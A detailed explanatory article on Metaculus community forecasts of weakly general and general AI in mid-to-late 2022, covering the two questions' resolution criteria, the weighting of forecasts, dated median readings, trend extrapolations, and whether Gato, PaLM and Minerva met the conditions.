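# Metaculus forecasts of artificial general intelligence, July to November 2022

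## The two Metaculus questions and how their dates were computed

Metaculus is a public forecasting website started by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, and Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist. According to its documentation, users directly state the probabilities they give to future events, and the site combines them into one forecast. It scores every forecaster once the outcome is known. Metaculus isn't a prediction market, because its users don't buy or sell anything.

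Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people can do. There is no agreed test for it, so a forecasting question about AGI has to specify what would count. Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the site's administrators settle it. The site's main AGI dates in 2022 came from two questions with different criteria.

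The weak question (number 3479), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is about when someone will publicly announce the first such system. A user named Anthony wrote it, and it opened for forecasts on 18 January 2020. The strong question (number 5121), *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), sets harder conditions. Matthew Barnett wrote it, and it opened on 23 August 2020.

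### From one user's curve to a community date

On a question about timing, a user draws a curve over a range of dates to show how probable each period is, using sliders to set the peak and shape. Users can combine up to five curves to make a more complicated shape. The range on the weak question runs from March 2020 to January 2200, and a forecaster who doubts that anyone will ever build such a system can put probability after the last date.

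The median date is the one by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the conditions will have been met. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates for a 25% and a 75% chance. According to a reply under Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), the weak question had a lower quartile of 2026, a median of 2032 and an upper quartile of 2044 on 20 April 2022. Quoting only the median that day left out how wide the forecast was, with a 25% chance of a date after 2044.

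All those figures come from the community prediction, the site's combined forecast from all users. The site takes each user's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. With 298 forecasters, the newest forecast weighs about 150 times as much as the middle one and over eleven million times as much as the oldest. The newest 22 forecasts hold half of the total weight.

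The number 298 comes from one of the AGI questions, which had that many forecasters at one point in spring 2022. According to a rule of thumb then in circulation, about the square root of the number of forecasters, here 17 or 18, is enough to move the community prediction substantially. Nearly that many forecasts had come in over the preceding week, and the median had moved from 2043 to 2039.

Metaculus gives the same square-root rule in its documentation and clarifies that a user who updates an old forecast counts as much as a newcomer, since either one's forecast becomes the newest. The weights also support the rule, since the newest 18 of 298 forecasts carry about 43% of the weight, though they are only 6% of the forecasts. Suppose those 18 users all give an 80% chance of AGI by some date, and the other 280 give 30%. If the combined curve is a weighted average of the individual ones, the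 community's chance for that date is just over 50%, and the date becomes the new median. With equal weights, the chance would be 33%.

The question with 298 forecasters was almost certainly the weak one. Commenters under Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noted on 12 April that the weak question had gone from 284 to 354 forecasters in a month, and that about 60 of them had joined in the last few days, so the count was in the 290s shortly before. If none of the older users had updated their forecasts in those few days, the weighting would have given the 60 newcomers over 80% of the total weight.

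The community prediction does not weight users by their track records, so a first-time visitor and the best forecaster on the site count the same if they forecast at the same moment. Metaculus also computed a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users according to a model of their skill. For questions that resolved in 2021, the two were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. These scores do not measure accuracy on questions about the 2030s or 2040s.

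### The weak question

The full text of the question is preserved in a copy that circulated as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The question requires a single AI system to meet four conditions, all described as easy for a typical college-educated person to meet.

1. It must reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with a person and a program and try to tell which is which.
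2. It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. These are sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?)
3. It must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system has to work from images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct from the SAT.
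4. It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The first condition refers to the Loebner Prize, a real contest with its own rules. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the format of the 2018 finals. Four judges, four programs and four people took part over four rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes of typed conversation with one program and one person. A program that fooled half the judges would win silver. Mitsuku, the chatbot that won bronze in 2018, fell far short of that. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest, so by 2022 no system could win the actual medal, and somebody would have had to stage an equivalent test. The post argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions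 because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep pressing on a weak point after finding it.

The AI must also be "unified", meaning that one integrated system must meet all four conditions. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress while it plays the game. The question's author adds that this is mainly meant to rule out a bundle of specialised parts, rather than to serve as a further test of introspection. A company with a record-breaking game player and a separate record-breaking language model would not have a weakly general AI.

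The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can meet the conditions, so in principle nobody has to run the four tests in public. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes much later.

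The title of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* did not originally include the word "weakly". Its URL still reflects an earlier title about AGI, and early copies of the text define "an artificial general intelligence" where later ones have "AI system". The four conditions stayed the same. A writer from the period who mentions "the Metaculus AGI date" may well mean the weak question.

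### The strong question

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the strong question with its full text, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. There are again four tasks, but they are ones that "at least some humans" can complete, which is a much higher bar than the typical graduate.

1. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and do their best to expose the machine.
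2. It must have general robotic skills, enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. Others may supply the robot's body.
3. It must answer questions across many fields, with at least 75% accuracy in every subject and 90% on average, on a data set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The set, usually known as MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
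4. It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, a benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts, so it can't write a hundred programs and submit the best one.

This wording applied in 2022, but some of it must have been written after the question opened in August 2020, because it mentions a "circa-2021" model kit and APPS, which came out in 2021. Barnett or the site's staff must have revised the text, so forecasts from the question's first months may have been based on somewhat different conditions.

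The strong question has the same "unified" clause, with model car assembly in place of the video game. The rules for settling it are a little looser. It can be settled by a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts, whichever comes first, while the weak question uses the three-person vote only for disputes. A single success is enough for the Turing test and the model car, and Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

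The strong list does not include all the conditions on the weak list. Montezuma's Revenge appears only on the weak list, and nothing on the strong list tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game in under 100 hours. The strong list also has no counterpart to the SAT condition, with its page images and its limit on training exams. The weak list, in turn, does not require a system to move a physical object or write code. The two lists correspond only in their Turing tests, where the strong version is clearly harder.

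So the strong question could in principle resolve first, for example if someone built a robot that could talk, program and assemble model cars but had never played an Atari game. Forecasters evidently didn't expect that. On 20 April 2022 the strong question had a median of 2045 and quartiles of 2032 and 2067, while the weak question had a median of 2032.

### The dates before July 2022

The weak question's date had already moved a lot before the famous fall. The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts it at 2050 in early 2020, when the question had only about 20 forecasters. Within months it was close to the date it would reach in April 2022. Greg Colbourn, commenting under Leong's post, dated the low point of 2032 to August 2020, while another commenter there found the same date in November. The forecast then moved later for about a year.

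Two blogs followed the fall in the forecast dates as it happened. Scott Alexander covered it in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), and *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* (2022) repeatedly added the latest date from the Metaculus page, sometimes twice in one day.

| Time of reading | Question | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | weak | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | weak | 2032 | comment under Leong |
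| October 2021 | weak | 2047 | comment under Leong |
| About spring 2022 | weak | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| About spring 2022 | strong | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | weak | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | weak | 2033 | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 19 April 2022, 2 p.m. | weak | November 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* |
| 20 April 2022 | weak | 6 February 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* |
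| 20 April 2022 | strong | 2045 | reply under Gaensbauer |
| 21 April 2022 | weak | 30 January 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* |
| 19 June 2022 | weak | 9 January 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* |
| 22 June 2022 | weak | 5 March 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* |

Leong's figure takes some detective work, because the post is about "the first AGI" and doesn't name the weak question. But 2036 fits neatly between the weak question's 2042 and its 2033, and it is nine years earlier than the strong question's date of eight days later. The history that Colbourn gives also reaches back to August 2020, when the strong question was at most a week or so old, and Alexander has the weak question at 2033 at some point in 2020. So the low of 2032 and the high of 2047 belong to the weak question as well. (It would be easy to set that 2047 next to the strong question's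 2045 and conclude that hardly anything had changed.)

The change in the strong question's forecast is much less certain, because The Decoder's "mid-2057" is a recollection from a year later and there is only one reading from April to compare it with. If both figures are right, the forecast date moved about twelve years earlier, slightly more than the weak question's ten or eleven years up to 21 April.

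The April drop came just after Google presented PaLM, a very large language model, at the start of the month. In May, Google's sister company DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. By 19 June the weak question's median had moved another three years closer. The blog has no readings for the eight weeks between the April drop and that date, so the timing alone can't show whether Gato caused the second drop.

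## What the forecasts showed from July to November 2022

In June 2022, the forecast dates for the weak and strong AGI questions were nine and a half years apart. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, a guide to ways of tracking progress towards AGI, lists October 2028 for the weak question, with 497 forecasters, and April 2038 for the strong question, with 239. The record for the next five months consists mostly of dates that bloggers, researchers and forecasters happened to write down.

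### Question 4815 and the top forecasters

Question 4815, Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), opened on 15 July 2020. Its 81 participants guessed what date the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When it closed on 26 April 2022, the median guess was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030, and the participants had given a date that early less than a one in four chance.

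The miss was surprisingly bad, because the weak question's community date was already January 2032 five days before question 4815 closed. Some participants may never have updated their old guesses. Others may have expected the April drop to reverse, as the 2020 drop had.

The full title mentions only "the first Artificial General Intelligence", which almost certainly meant the weak AGI question rather than the strong one. The strong question opened five weeks after 4815, while the weak question was by then six months old and originally had a title about AGI. The answer also fits the weak question much better. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), which continues the log in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033*, lists the weak question's community date on 3 July as 21 March 2029, 15 months from June 2030. The strong question's community date was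 2036 at one point in July, six years away.

The June 2030 date isn't directly comparable with the community dates because it comes from a selected group of top forecasters, not all users. Comparing their date at the start of July with New Savanna's community date of 30 October 2027 for 9 December would make the weak AGI forecast appear to move 32 months earlier. The community date itself moved about 17 months earlier, so almost half of the apparent shift would come from switching groups. The May 2035 figure is even less comparable, because its quartiles show uncertainty about the top forecasters' opinion nine weeks later, not about AGI itself.

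Newcomers might have caused the community's date to move earlier in the spring. If newcomers alone had believed in an early date, the top forecasters' date on 1 July should have been much later than the community's. It was only 15 months later, which suggests that others also expected an early date.

### The dated readings

Several of the other readings come from research on forecasting. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 study in which teams of forecasters debated long-term risks. They report both Metaculus dates as they stood on 31 October, when participants stopped updating their forecasts. They also quote one team's notes, which give 2042 as Metaculus' AGI date. The notes must date from between late August and the end of October, because they mention the image generator Stable Diffusion, which came out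 in August.

Epoch AI, a research group, recorded the forecast for the strong question on 11 October for a review of AI timelines. Max Roser of Our World in Data gives the November forecast for the same question as 2040. Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), a magazine essay from that autumn, gives 2028 for a "digital-only" general AI. This must be the forecast for the weak question, because the strong one requires a robot. A Metaculus forecaster's comment on a forum gives two more dates for the strong question.

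| Time of reading | Question | Forecasters | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | weak | all users (497) | October 2028 | Transpolitica |
| June 2022 | strong | all users (239) | April 2038 | Transpolitica |
| 1 July 2022 | almost certainly weak | top forecasters | June 2030 | Metaculus |
| 3 July 2022 | weak | all users | 21 March 2029 | New Savanna |
| July 2022 | strong | all users | 28 June 2036 | forecaster's comment |
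| September 2022 | strong | all users | 30 July 2043 | forecaster's comment |
| Late August to October 2022 | strong | all users | 2042 | XPT team, in Hadshar |
| Autumn 2022 | weak | all users | 2028 | Return |
| 11 October 2022 | strong | all users (314) | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | weak | all users | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 31 October 2022 | strong | all users | 2040 | Hadshar |
| November 2022 | strong | all users | 2040 | Roser |
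| 9 December 2022 | weak | all users | 30 October 2027 | New Savanna |

There is no weak reading that definitely comes from August or September, and none at all from the last days before ChatGPT.

### The weak date drifted earlier

The weak date came 17 months closer between 3 July and 9 December. If nothing relevant happens, a median date should move slightly later, because forecasters have to remove the probability they had put on the months that have passed. So either people changed their minds or new people with earlier dates joined. The change was far slower than in spring, when the date came three years closer in the two months to 19 June.

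It's hard to tell how much of this happened before ChatGPT. The reading for 31 October gives only the year, 2028. If that means December 2028, the date had moved less than three months earlier since 3 July. If it means January 2028, the date had moved more than 14 months earlier. Transpolitica's figure shows that the date had also been in 2028 at some point in June. So the weak date may have drifted earlier through the summer and autumn, or it may have moved back and forth around the end of 2028 until November.

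A New Savanna post on 9 December suggested that if ChatGPT, then nine days old, had moved the forecast date, it wasn't by much. But the blog's previous reading was from July. Going by the 31 October reading, the date came between two and 14 months closer in the 39 days around the launch, and 14 months would be a big change.

### The strong date swung around 2040

The forecast date on the strong question moved from 2036 in July to 2043 in September, then came back to 2039, 2040 and 2040 in October and November. The last three readings alone would make the forecast look steadier than it was. The XPT team's figure of 2042 makes it less likely that the September reading was an error or a one-day outlier.

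The forecaster who recorded those two dates had more or less predicted the swing during an argument about whether anyone deserved credit for foreseeing the April fall. The forecaster gave an 80% chance that the strong date would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both predictions came true, since the date later returned from 2043 to March 2038. The forecaster made them to show that neither was impressive, because the date was so volatile that it would probably make a large move in each direction.

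The probability of AGI rose slowly around the median year, so small changes in probability could move the median by years, which helps explain the volatility. Epoch AI's figures for 11 October show a 29% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2039, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100, with 90% not reached until 2193. (Epoch AI filled some gaps in its tables from a fitted curve, so some of these figures may not be exact.) Between 2039 and 2050 the probability rises by little more than one percentage point a year. If all the forecasters had lowered their probabilities by five percentage points, the median would have moved from 2039 to about 2043. On the same curve, the probability rises by only about 12 percentage points between 2036 and 2043.

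Changes in who was forecasting probably contributed too. The number of forecasters rose from 239 in June to 314 on 11 October. If none of the original 239 had updated, the 75 newcomers would have held about 90% of the total weight. Many of the earlier forecasters surely did update, but a change in who had forecast recently could easily shift the forecast by a few years.

The strong date had no clear trend in these months. It began at April 2038 and ended slightly later, at 2040.

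The same swings can explain a 2037 forecast from 2022 that seems to contradict the 2040 readings. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives Metaculus' date for "truly general AI" as 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. These dates must come from the strong question, because by 2023 the weak question's date was far earlier than 2033. The site doesn't give the day of any reading. Someone who checked the strong question around midsummer 2022 could easily have found 2037, since the forecast was April 2038 in June and June 2036 in July. The 2037 reading could also be from December, after ChatGPT's release.

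The site describes the change from 2049 to 2037 as a fall of twelve years, but the date rose before it fell. The Decoder recalled that it stood at mid-2057 in about spring 2022. The XPT team, writing at the time in 2022, said the AGI date had dropped by 15 years "in recent months" to 2042, which also implies an earlier date of 2057. The Decoder's figure is therefore probably right, which would make the fall from the peak to 2037 about 20 years.

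### Drawing a line through the dates

In March 2023 a discussion on LessWrong, under Chris Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), turned to the strong question's whole history. One commenter plotted the median date against the day of the forecast and fitted a straight line. On this line, the date came 5.5 years closer with each calendar year. The commenter then extended the line until the forecast date and the calendar date were the same, which would mean that the community expected AGI that very day. The lines met on 9 October 2025. (A first version, with slightly different data, had a slope of 6.5 years per year and a meeting point around June 2025.)

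Someone then repeated the extrapolation with only the forecasts from 2022 onwards. The slope became 16 years per year, and the meeting point came almost two years earlier, on 31 October 2023.

Other commenters doubted that a straight line fit the forecasts. One thought the plot looked like an upside-down V, with the date moving later throughout 2021 and then earlier. Another saw a single steep update in early 2022, after which the date was nearly flat, or perhaps falling slowly with a lot of noise. If the second reading is right, the slope of 16 comes mostly from that one update, and there's no reason to expect another of the same size every year.

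The readings for the second half of 2022 favour the jump over a steady trend. Between mid-June and mid-November, the forecast date for strong AGI moved later, from April 2038 to 2040. At a steady rate of 16 years per year, it would have come almost seven years closer, and at 5.5 years per year, more than two years closer.

The flat stretch ended before the discussion took place. Leong's post puts the strong AGI date about ten years away, around 2033, seven years earlier than in November. That suggests the date dropped twice, in spring 2022 and in the four months after ChatGPT's launch, with a noisy plateau in between. A straight line through the whole period makes the two drops look like one continuous decline.

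Return's essay had used the same method on the weak question a few months earlier. Its author called the technique "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting". According to the essay, the date had "consistently trended downward", and the trend line would reach a forecast date of 2025 by the year 2025, so AGI would arrive by then. But the weak date had moved later, from 2032 to 2047, between August 2020 and October 2021, so the downward trend was consistent only after that.

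### Later dates

On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Leong gave the date for the weak question as a little over two years away, around mid-2025. The Decoder's 2023 article gives January 2026 for the weak question and October 2031 for the strong one.

The strong question had not resolved by either of the extrapolated dates, October 2023 and October 2025. The forecast date for the weak question began to move later again. In 2025 it was 19 April 2027, and by mid-2026 it was 23 June 2028, with quartiles of November 2026 and March 2032. Forecasters had also given 2028 on 31 October 2022, although AI had improved enormously in between.

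The strong question's forecast changed much more. According to Metaculus, it was 4 April 2030 in early 2025 and had moved back to February 2033 in mid-2026, with quartiles of March 2029 and June 2041. The two questions' dates were then less than five years apart, compared with about twelve in October 2022. By early December 2026, the strong question had 1,900 forecasters, and Metaculus gave its date as 15 April 2030.

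## Whether Gato and Minerva met any of the conditions

By July 2022, forecasters could compare three new models with the conditions: PaLM, Gato and Minerva, a mathematics model that Google made from PaLM. None of them demonstrably met any of the four numbered conditions on either list, but Gato could reasonably be called "unified", and Minerva's results suggested that the mathematics in the SAT condition was within reach.

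### Gato as a unified system

According to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of 12 May, Gato uses the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) for all its tasks. It works much like a language model. It converts words, pieces of images, button presses and arm movements into tokens, the small units that such models process, and predicts the next token. The preceding tokens determine whether that token is a word or a button press.

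Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato on 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it reached at least half the score of the expert it had learned from.

One forecaster on the weak question explained on LessWrong that their main doubt had been whether anyone would try to combine language and game playing in one system. If researchers never found that combination exciting, the question could stay open long after each ability existed separately. Gato combined the two. The forecaster had predicted 2034 when the community predicted 2042, and moved to 2026 in response to Gato.

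For this argument, it mattered only that a major lab had chosen to build Gato, not how well Gato did any one thing. But Gato may not account for all eight years, because the community's date had already fallen to early 2032 before Gato came out, and the forecaster acknowledged deferring somewhat to the community.

Some machine learning researchers were much less impressed. DeepMind had trained Gato largely on recordings of specialist programs, each very good at one task. One researcher asked whether Gato was any more of a generalist than a folder of those programs with a small script to pick the right one. If it wasn't, it was close to being the kind of bundle of specialised parts that the "unified" clause is meant to exclude.

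A commenter under Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026) read the clause more generously. On this view, a single network trained on many tasks is unified by construction, because nobody can separate it into, say, a chess part and a chat part. Gato's architecture therefore fits the clause's ban on cobbled-together systems, but a unified system should also be able to do things like report on its progress during a game. Reed and colleagues tested Gato's conversation and game playing separately, so they didn't show that it could do this.

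### What Gato could not do

Gato played 23 Atari games at least as well as an average person, but Montezuma's Revenge was not one of them. Its training also fit poorly with the condition's limit of 100 hours of play. For each Atari game, DeepMind first trained a specialist agent for 200 million steps, then trained Gato to imitate recordings of that agent. Even if each step was a single frame, at 60 frames a second, the specialist played for more than 900 hours.

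One critic noticed that a developer might get around the limit by training a system on very similar games first and spending the 100 hours only on Montezuma's Revenge, which the criteria don't forbid. Gato seemed a natural candidate because it was trained on dozens of Atari games, but that training didn't help it with the one Atari game that Reed and colleagues had kept out of the training data to test this.

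Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether Gato could learn a new game in the relevant sense. One argued that it could only mimic, because it didn't simulate the results of different actions and its weights stayed fixed while it played. Another replied that models with fixed weights can still learn a task from examples in their context (the recent tokens they can use). Large language models can do this, but Gato's context was only 1,024 tokens, usually too short to fit a demonstration of a new task. DeepMind's researchers therefore had to fine-tune Gato (train it a little further) on examples instead.

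The short context was a problem for the Turing test too. A context of 1,024 tokens holds about 750 words of ordinary English, and a judge with 25 minutes could easily exceed that and ask about something from the start of the conversation. The judge would probably have exposed Gato sooner, since Reed and colleagues acknowledge that its replies were often superficial or wrong.

Gato was more impressive with the robot arm, matching a specialist at a block-stacking task after fine-tuning on only ten examples. The strong question requires a system to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, which is a much longer and more intricate job.

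Some of these weaknesses may have come from Gato's size. DeepMind kept it to about 1.2 billion parameters (weights) so that it could control the robot arm in real time, while PaLM had 540 billion. Someone who expected a lab to build a much larger Gato soon could therefore move their forecast much earlier without thinking that Gato itself was close to meeting the conditions.

### PaLM and the conditions in text

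PaLM was a better candidate for the text-only conditions, such as the Winograd sentences, but it had no way to play a video game or read an exam page.

The strong question's knowledge test, MMLU, was further off. The question required an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. On the science and mathematics subjects, PaLM averaged 58.7% and Minerva, with its best method, averaged 75.0%, so Minerva almost certainly scored below 75% in some of them. The best result by any model on the whole test was about 68% at the end of June 2022.

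### How Minerva reached 50% on MATH

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced the model on 30 June in *Minerva*. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe it in full in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical content, taking care to preserve the formulas when they cleaned the pages.

Their main test was MATH, a set of about 12,000 school mathematics problems, many from competitions. Minerva received four worked examples before each problem and then wrote its own solution step by step. The largest version did this 64 times per problem, and the researchers took the most common final answer. This majority vote works because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers.

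| Model | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's davinci-002 | 19.1% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, one answer | 33.6% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, majority vote | 50.3% |

The extra training added about 25 percentage points to PaLM's score and the vote another 17.

Minerva's score on MATH was far higher than forecasters had expected. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI benchmarks. For MATH they predicted 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 figure surprisingly high, but Minerva nearly reached it on 30 June 2022. The previous published record was 6.9%, so the 2022 forecast would have been too high if Google had released the result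 a day later.

The forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress, even allowing for lucky timing. The contest's website limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which might explain part of the miss. But Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought there was about a 90% chance that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, with no such limit. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

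Scores on MMLU and on a video recognition test beat the forecasts, but scores on recognising deliberately distorted images fell short.

### Why this was not the SAT condition

Minerva also took Poland's national mathematics exam, which about 270,000 high-school students sit each year. The version with 62 billion parameters scored 57%, the national average in 2021, and the largest version scored 65%. These results didn't meet the SAT condition, for several reasons.

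The most basic difference is that the system must work from images of the exam pages, while Minerva could only read text, with formulas typed in LaTeX, a notation mathematicians use. Somebody would have had to transcribe the exam first and describe any graphs or figures in words.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also didn't report an SAT score. The Polish exam is a reasonable rough measure of Minerva's ability, but the SAT condition requires the 75th percentile, and 57% on the Polish exam was only average. The larger model's 65% was above average, but its percentile is unclear. Commenters on LessWrong noted that this was the basic version of the exam, which many students take only because they have to pass it.

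The conditions also limited the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams. Minerva's training data included web pages from homework-help sites, where old SAT questions could easily appear, and the researchers had no reason to count them.

Minerva couldn't play Montezuma's Revenge, so it couldn't have met all the conditions even if it had done very well on a typed-out SAT. It did write out its reasoning, which is one of the abilities mentioned in the "unified" clause. The researchers checked a sample of the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning, or 30% on the hardest problems.

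### Had Minerva memorised the answers?

Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for memorisation in three ways. They searched the mathematical web pages for the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved most consistently, and found none. They changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and it did about as well as before. They also threw out solutions that closely resembled the official ones, which made little difference to the score.

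Another worry, raised by a LessWrong commenter, was that Minerva might have memorised facts that are useful in exams and rarely anywhere else. One of Google's showcase problems involves the variance of the first n natural numbers, a measure of how spread out they are. Minerva stated that it equals (n² − 1)/12, with no derivation. The commenter had a mathematics degree but didn't know this formula.

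The researchers tested for memorised problems and solutions, so their results can't rule out that Minerva relied on memorised facts and formulas. The paper says that recalling facts such as trigonometric identities was a crucial part of Minerva's solutions. This hardly matters for the SAT condition, since students memorise formulas for the SAT too, but it's a better reason to doubt that the MATH score reflected general mathematical ability.

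### How far the result should have moved timelines

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the strong question, had bet against people who expected AGI soon. One milestone in the bet was a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator. After Minerva, Barnett put his chance of winning at about 50% for the version of the bet that ran to 2026 and 25% for the one that ran to 2030.

Barnett's median date for AGI, however, moved earlier by only a few years. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of hard competition problems. When he downloaded it, he found that many of the problems only required plugging numbers into a formula, and that ordinary mathematical software could solve some of them. The old record of 6.9% also came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. Barnett concluded mainly that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than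 that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

One critic agreed that the result showed more about what existing models could already do than about new progress, but thought it should still have made Barnett's timelines much shorter. The critic argued that if much of the ability had been latent in models that existed when Barnett made the bet, he had been underestimating them. Barnett answered that he wouldn't have updated much if he'd known all along that language models could do simple problems. The critic offered a second bet on something harder than MATH, but Barnett declined, saying he had been too careless with the first.

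The scores support the critic's point about latent ability. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already available to the public, got 19.1% with the same four examples and without Minerva's extra training. That was almost three times the published record. Published records could therefore be a poor guide to how close existing models were to meeting a benchmark, including those in the AGI questions.

But Barnett was right that the difficulty of the problems matters. The researchers who created MATH had given 20 of its problems to each of several university students. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Minerva's 50.3% was therefore well within the range of students without any special talent. Metaculus forecasters may have seen it similarly, since one LessWrong commenter was surprised that the site's date for an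 AI winning Olympiad gold had barely moved. (The commenter wondered whether this was just because few people were forecasting on that question.)

### What happened to the conditions later

Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened four days after Minerva's announcement. Six months before Minerva, Barnett (2021) had already asked, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, what the score would be at the start of 2025. It turned out to be 94.8%. Models therefore went from solving half the problems to solving nearly all of them in two and a half years. If they reached that score without a calculator, they also passed the 90% mark in Barnett's bet a year before 2026.

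Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a separate question on whether an AI would do credibly well on a full SAT mathematics exam by 2025. The community forecast was 70% when that question closed. The full weak question was still open in mid-2026.

Our World in Data's copy of the question from March 2023 still includes the limit on SAT exams in the training data. In about 2024, a commenter on the EA Forum complained that current models had very probably seen more than ten exams and that companies were unlikely to disclose their training data. The limit was gone from the question by February 2026, most likely because it had become impossible to check. Removing it would not have helped Minerva, which couldn't read the exam pages.

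The strong question also became a little easier. Manifold's copy has the 75% minimum for every MMLU subject, but a copy of the Metaculus page saved on 26 February 2026 has only the 90% average.

Much can depend on such wording. In the discussion under Colbourn's post, which dates from January 2026, a commenter described another Metaculus question, about an AI that can build a programming system that can write speech-recognition software "from scratch". People commenting on that question were arguing that AI had already met the condition. The commenter agreed if following a standard recipe counted as "from scratch", but not if the AI had to come up with a new design.

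The same commenter thought that someone could fine-tune GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge to get a single system that could do all three. Another participant agreed that this was probably possible but said that nobody seemed to be doing it. The forecaster on the weak question had held the same doubt but gave it up in 2022 after seeing Gato.

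## What the dates were evidence of

A reader who saw 2040 on the strong question's page in October 2022 could take it as a forecast of when some system would meet the written conditions, as a forecast of when AGI in the ordinary sense would arrive, or as mostly a reflection of recent forecasters' mood.

### The written conditions and AGI in the ordinary sense

A user who wants points on Metaculus should forecast only when the resolution criteria will be met. Some clearly did, including one who moved their forecast to 2026 after Gato. That forecaster doubted that anyone would build a combined system, which hardly matters except under the written conditions. But points are a weak incentive on a question that may stay open for decades, and other users may just have entered their own idea of when AGI would arrive.

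All the tasks on both lists are fairly short, so a system could do every one of them and still be unable to replace most office workers because it can't keep a long project going. In April 2022, a commenter on the EA Forum warned that the four tasks on the weak AGI list were nearly solved and that solving them wouldn't automate all human work. A system could also be able to replace most office workers but fail some of the listed tasks.

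Much stronger systems could also exist for years without settling either question. One XPT team, forecasting a similar list, thought that probably nobody would aim for exactly those four abilities. The question might then not resolve until a far better system had them as a by-product, and even its developers might not care about proving that it could win at Montezuma's Revenge. A commenter pointed out in about 2024 that safety training is another obstacle. A judge in a Turing test could ask how to make chemical weapons, and any mainstream chatbot would reveal that it was a machine by responding with a stiff lecture. A developer could presumably train a version that refuses more like a person would, but someone would have to choose to do that.

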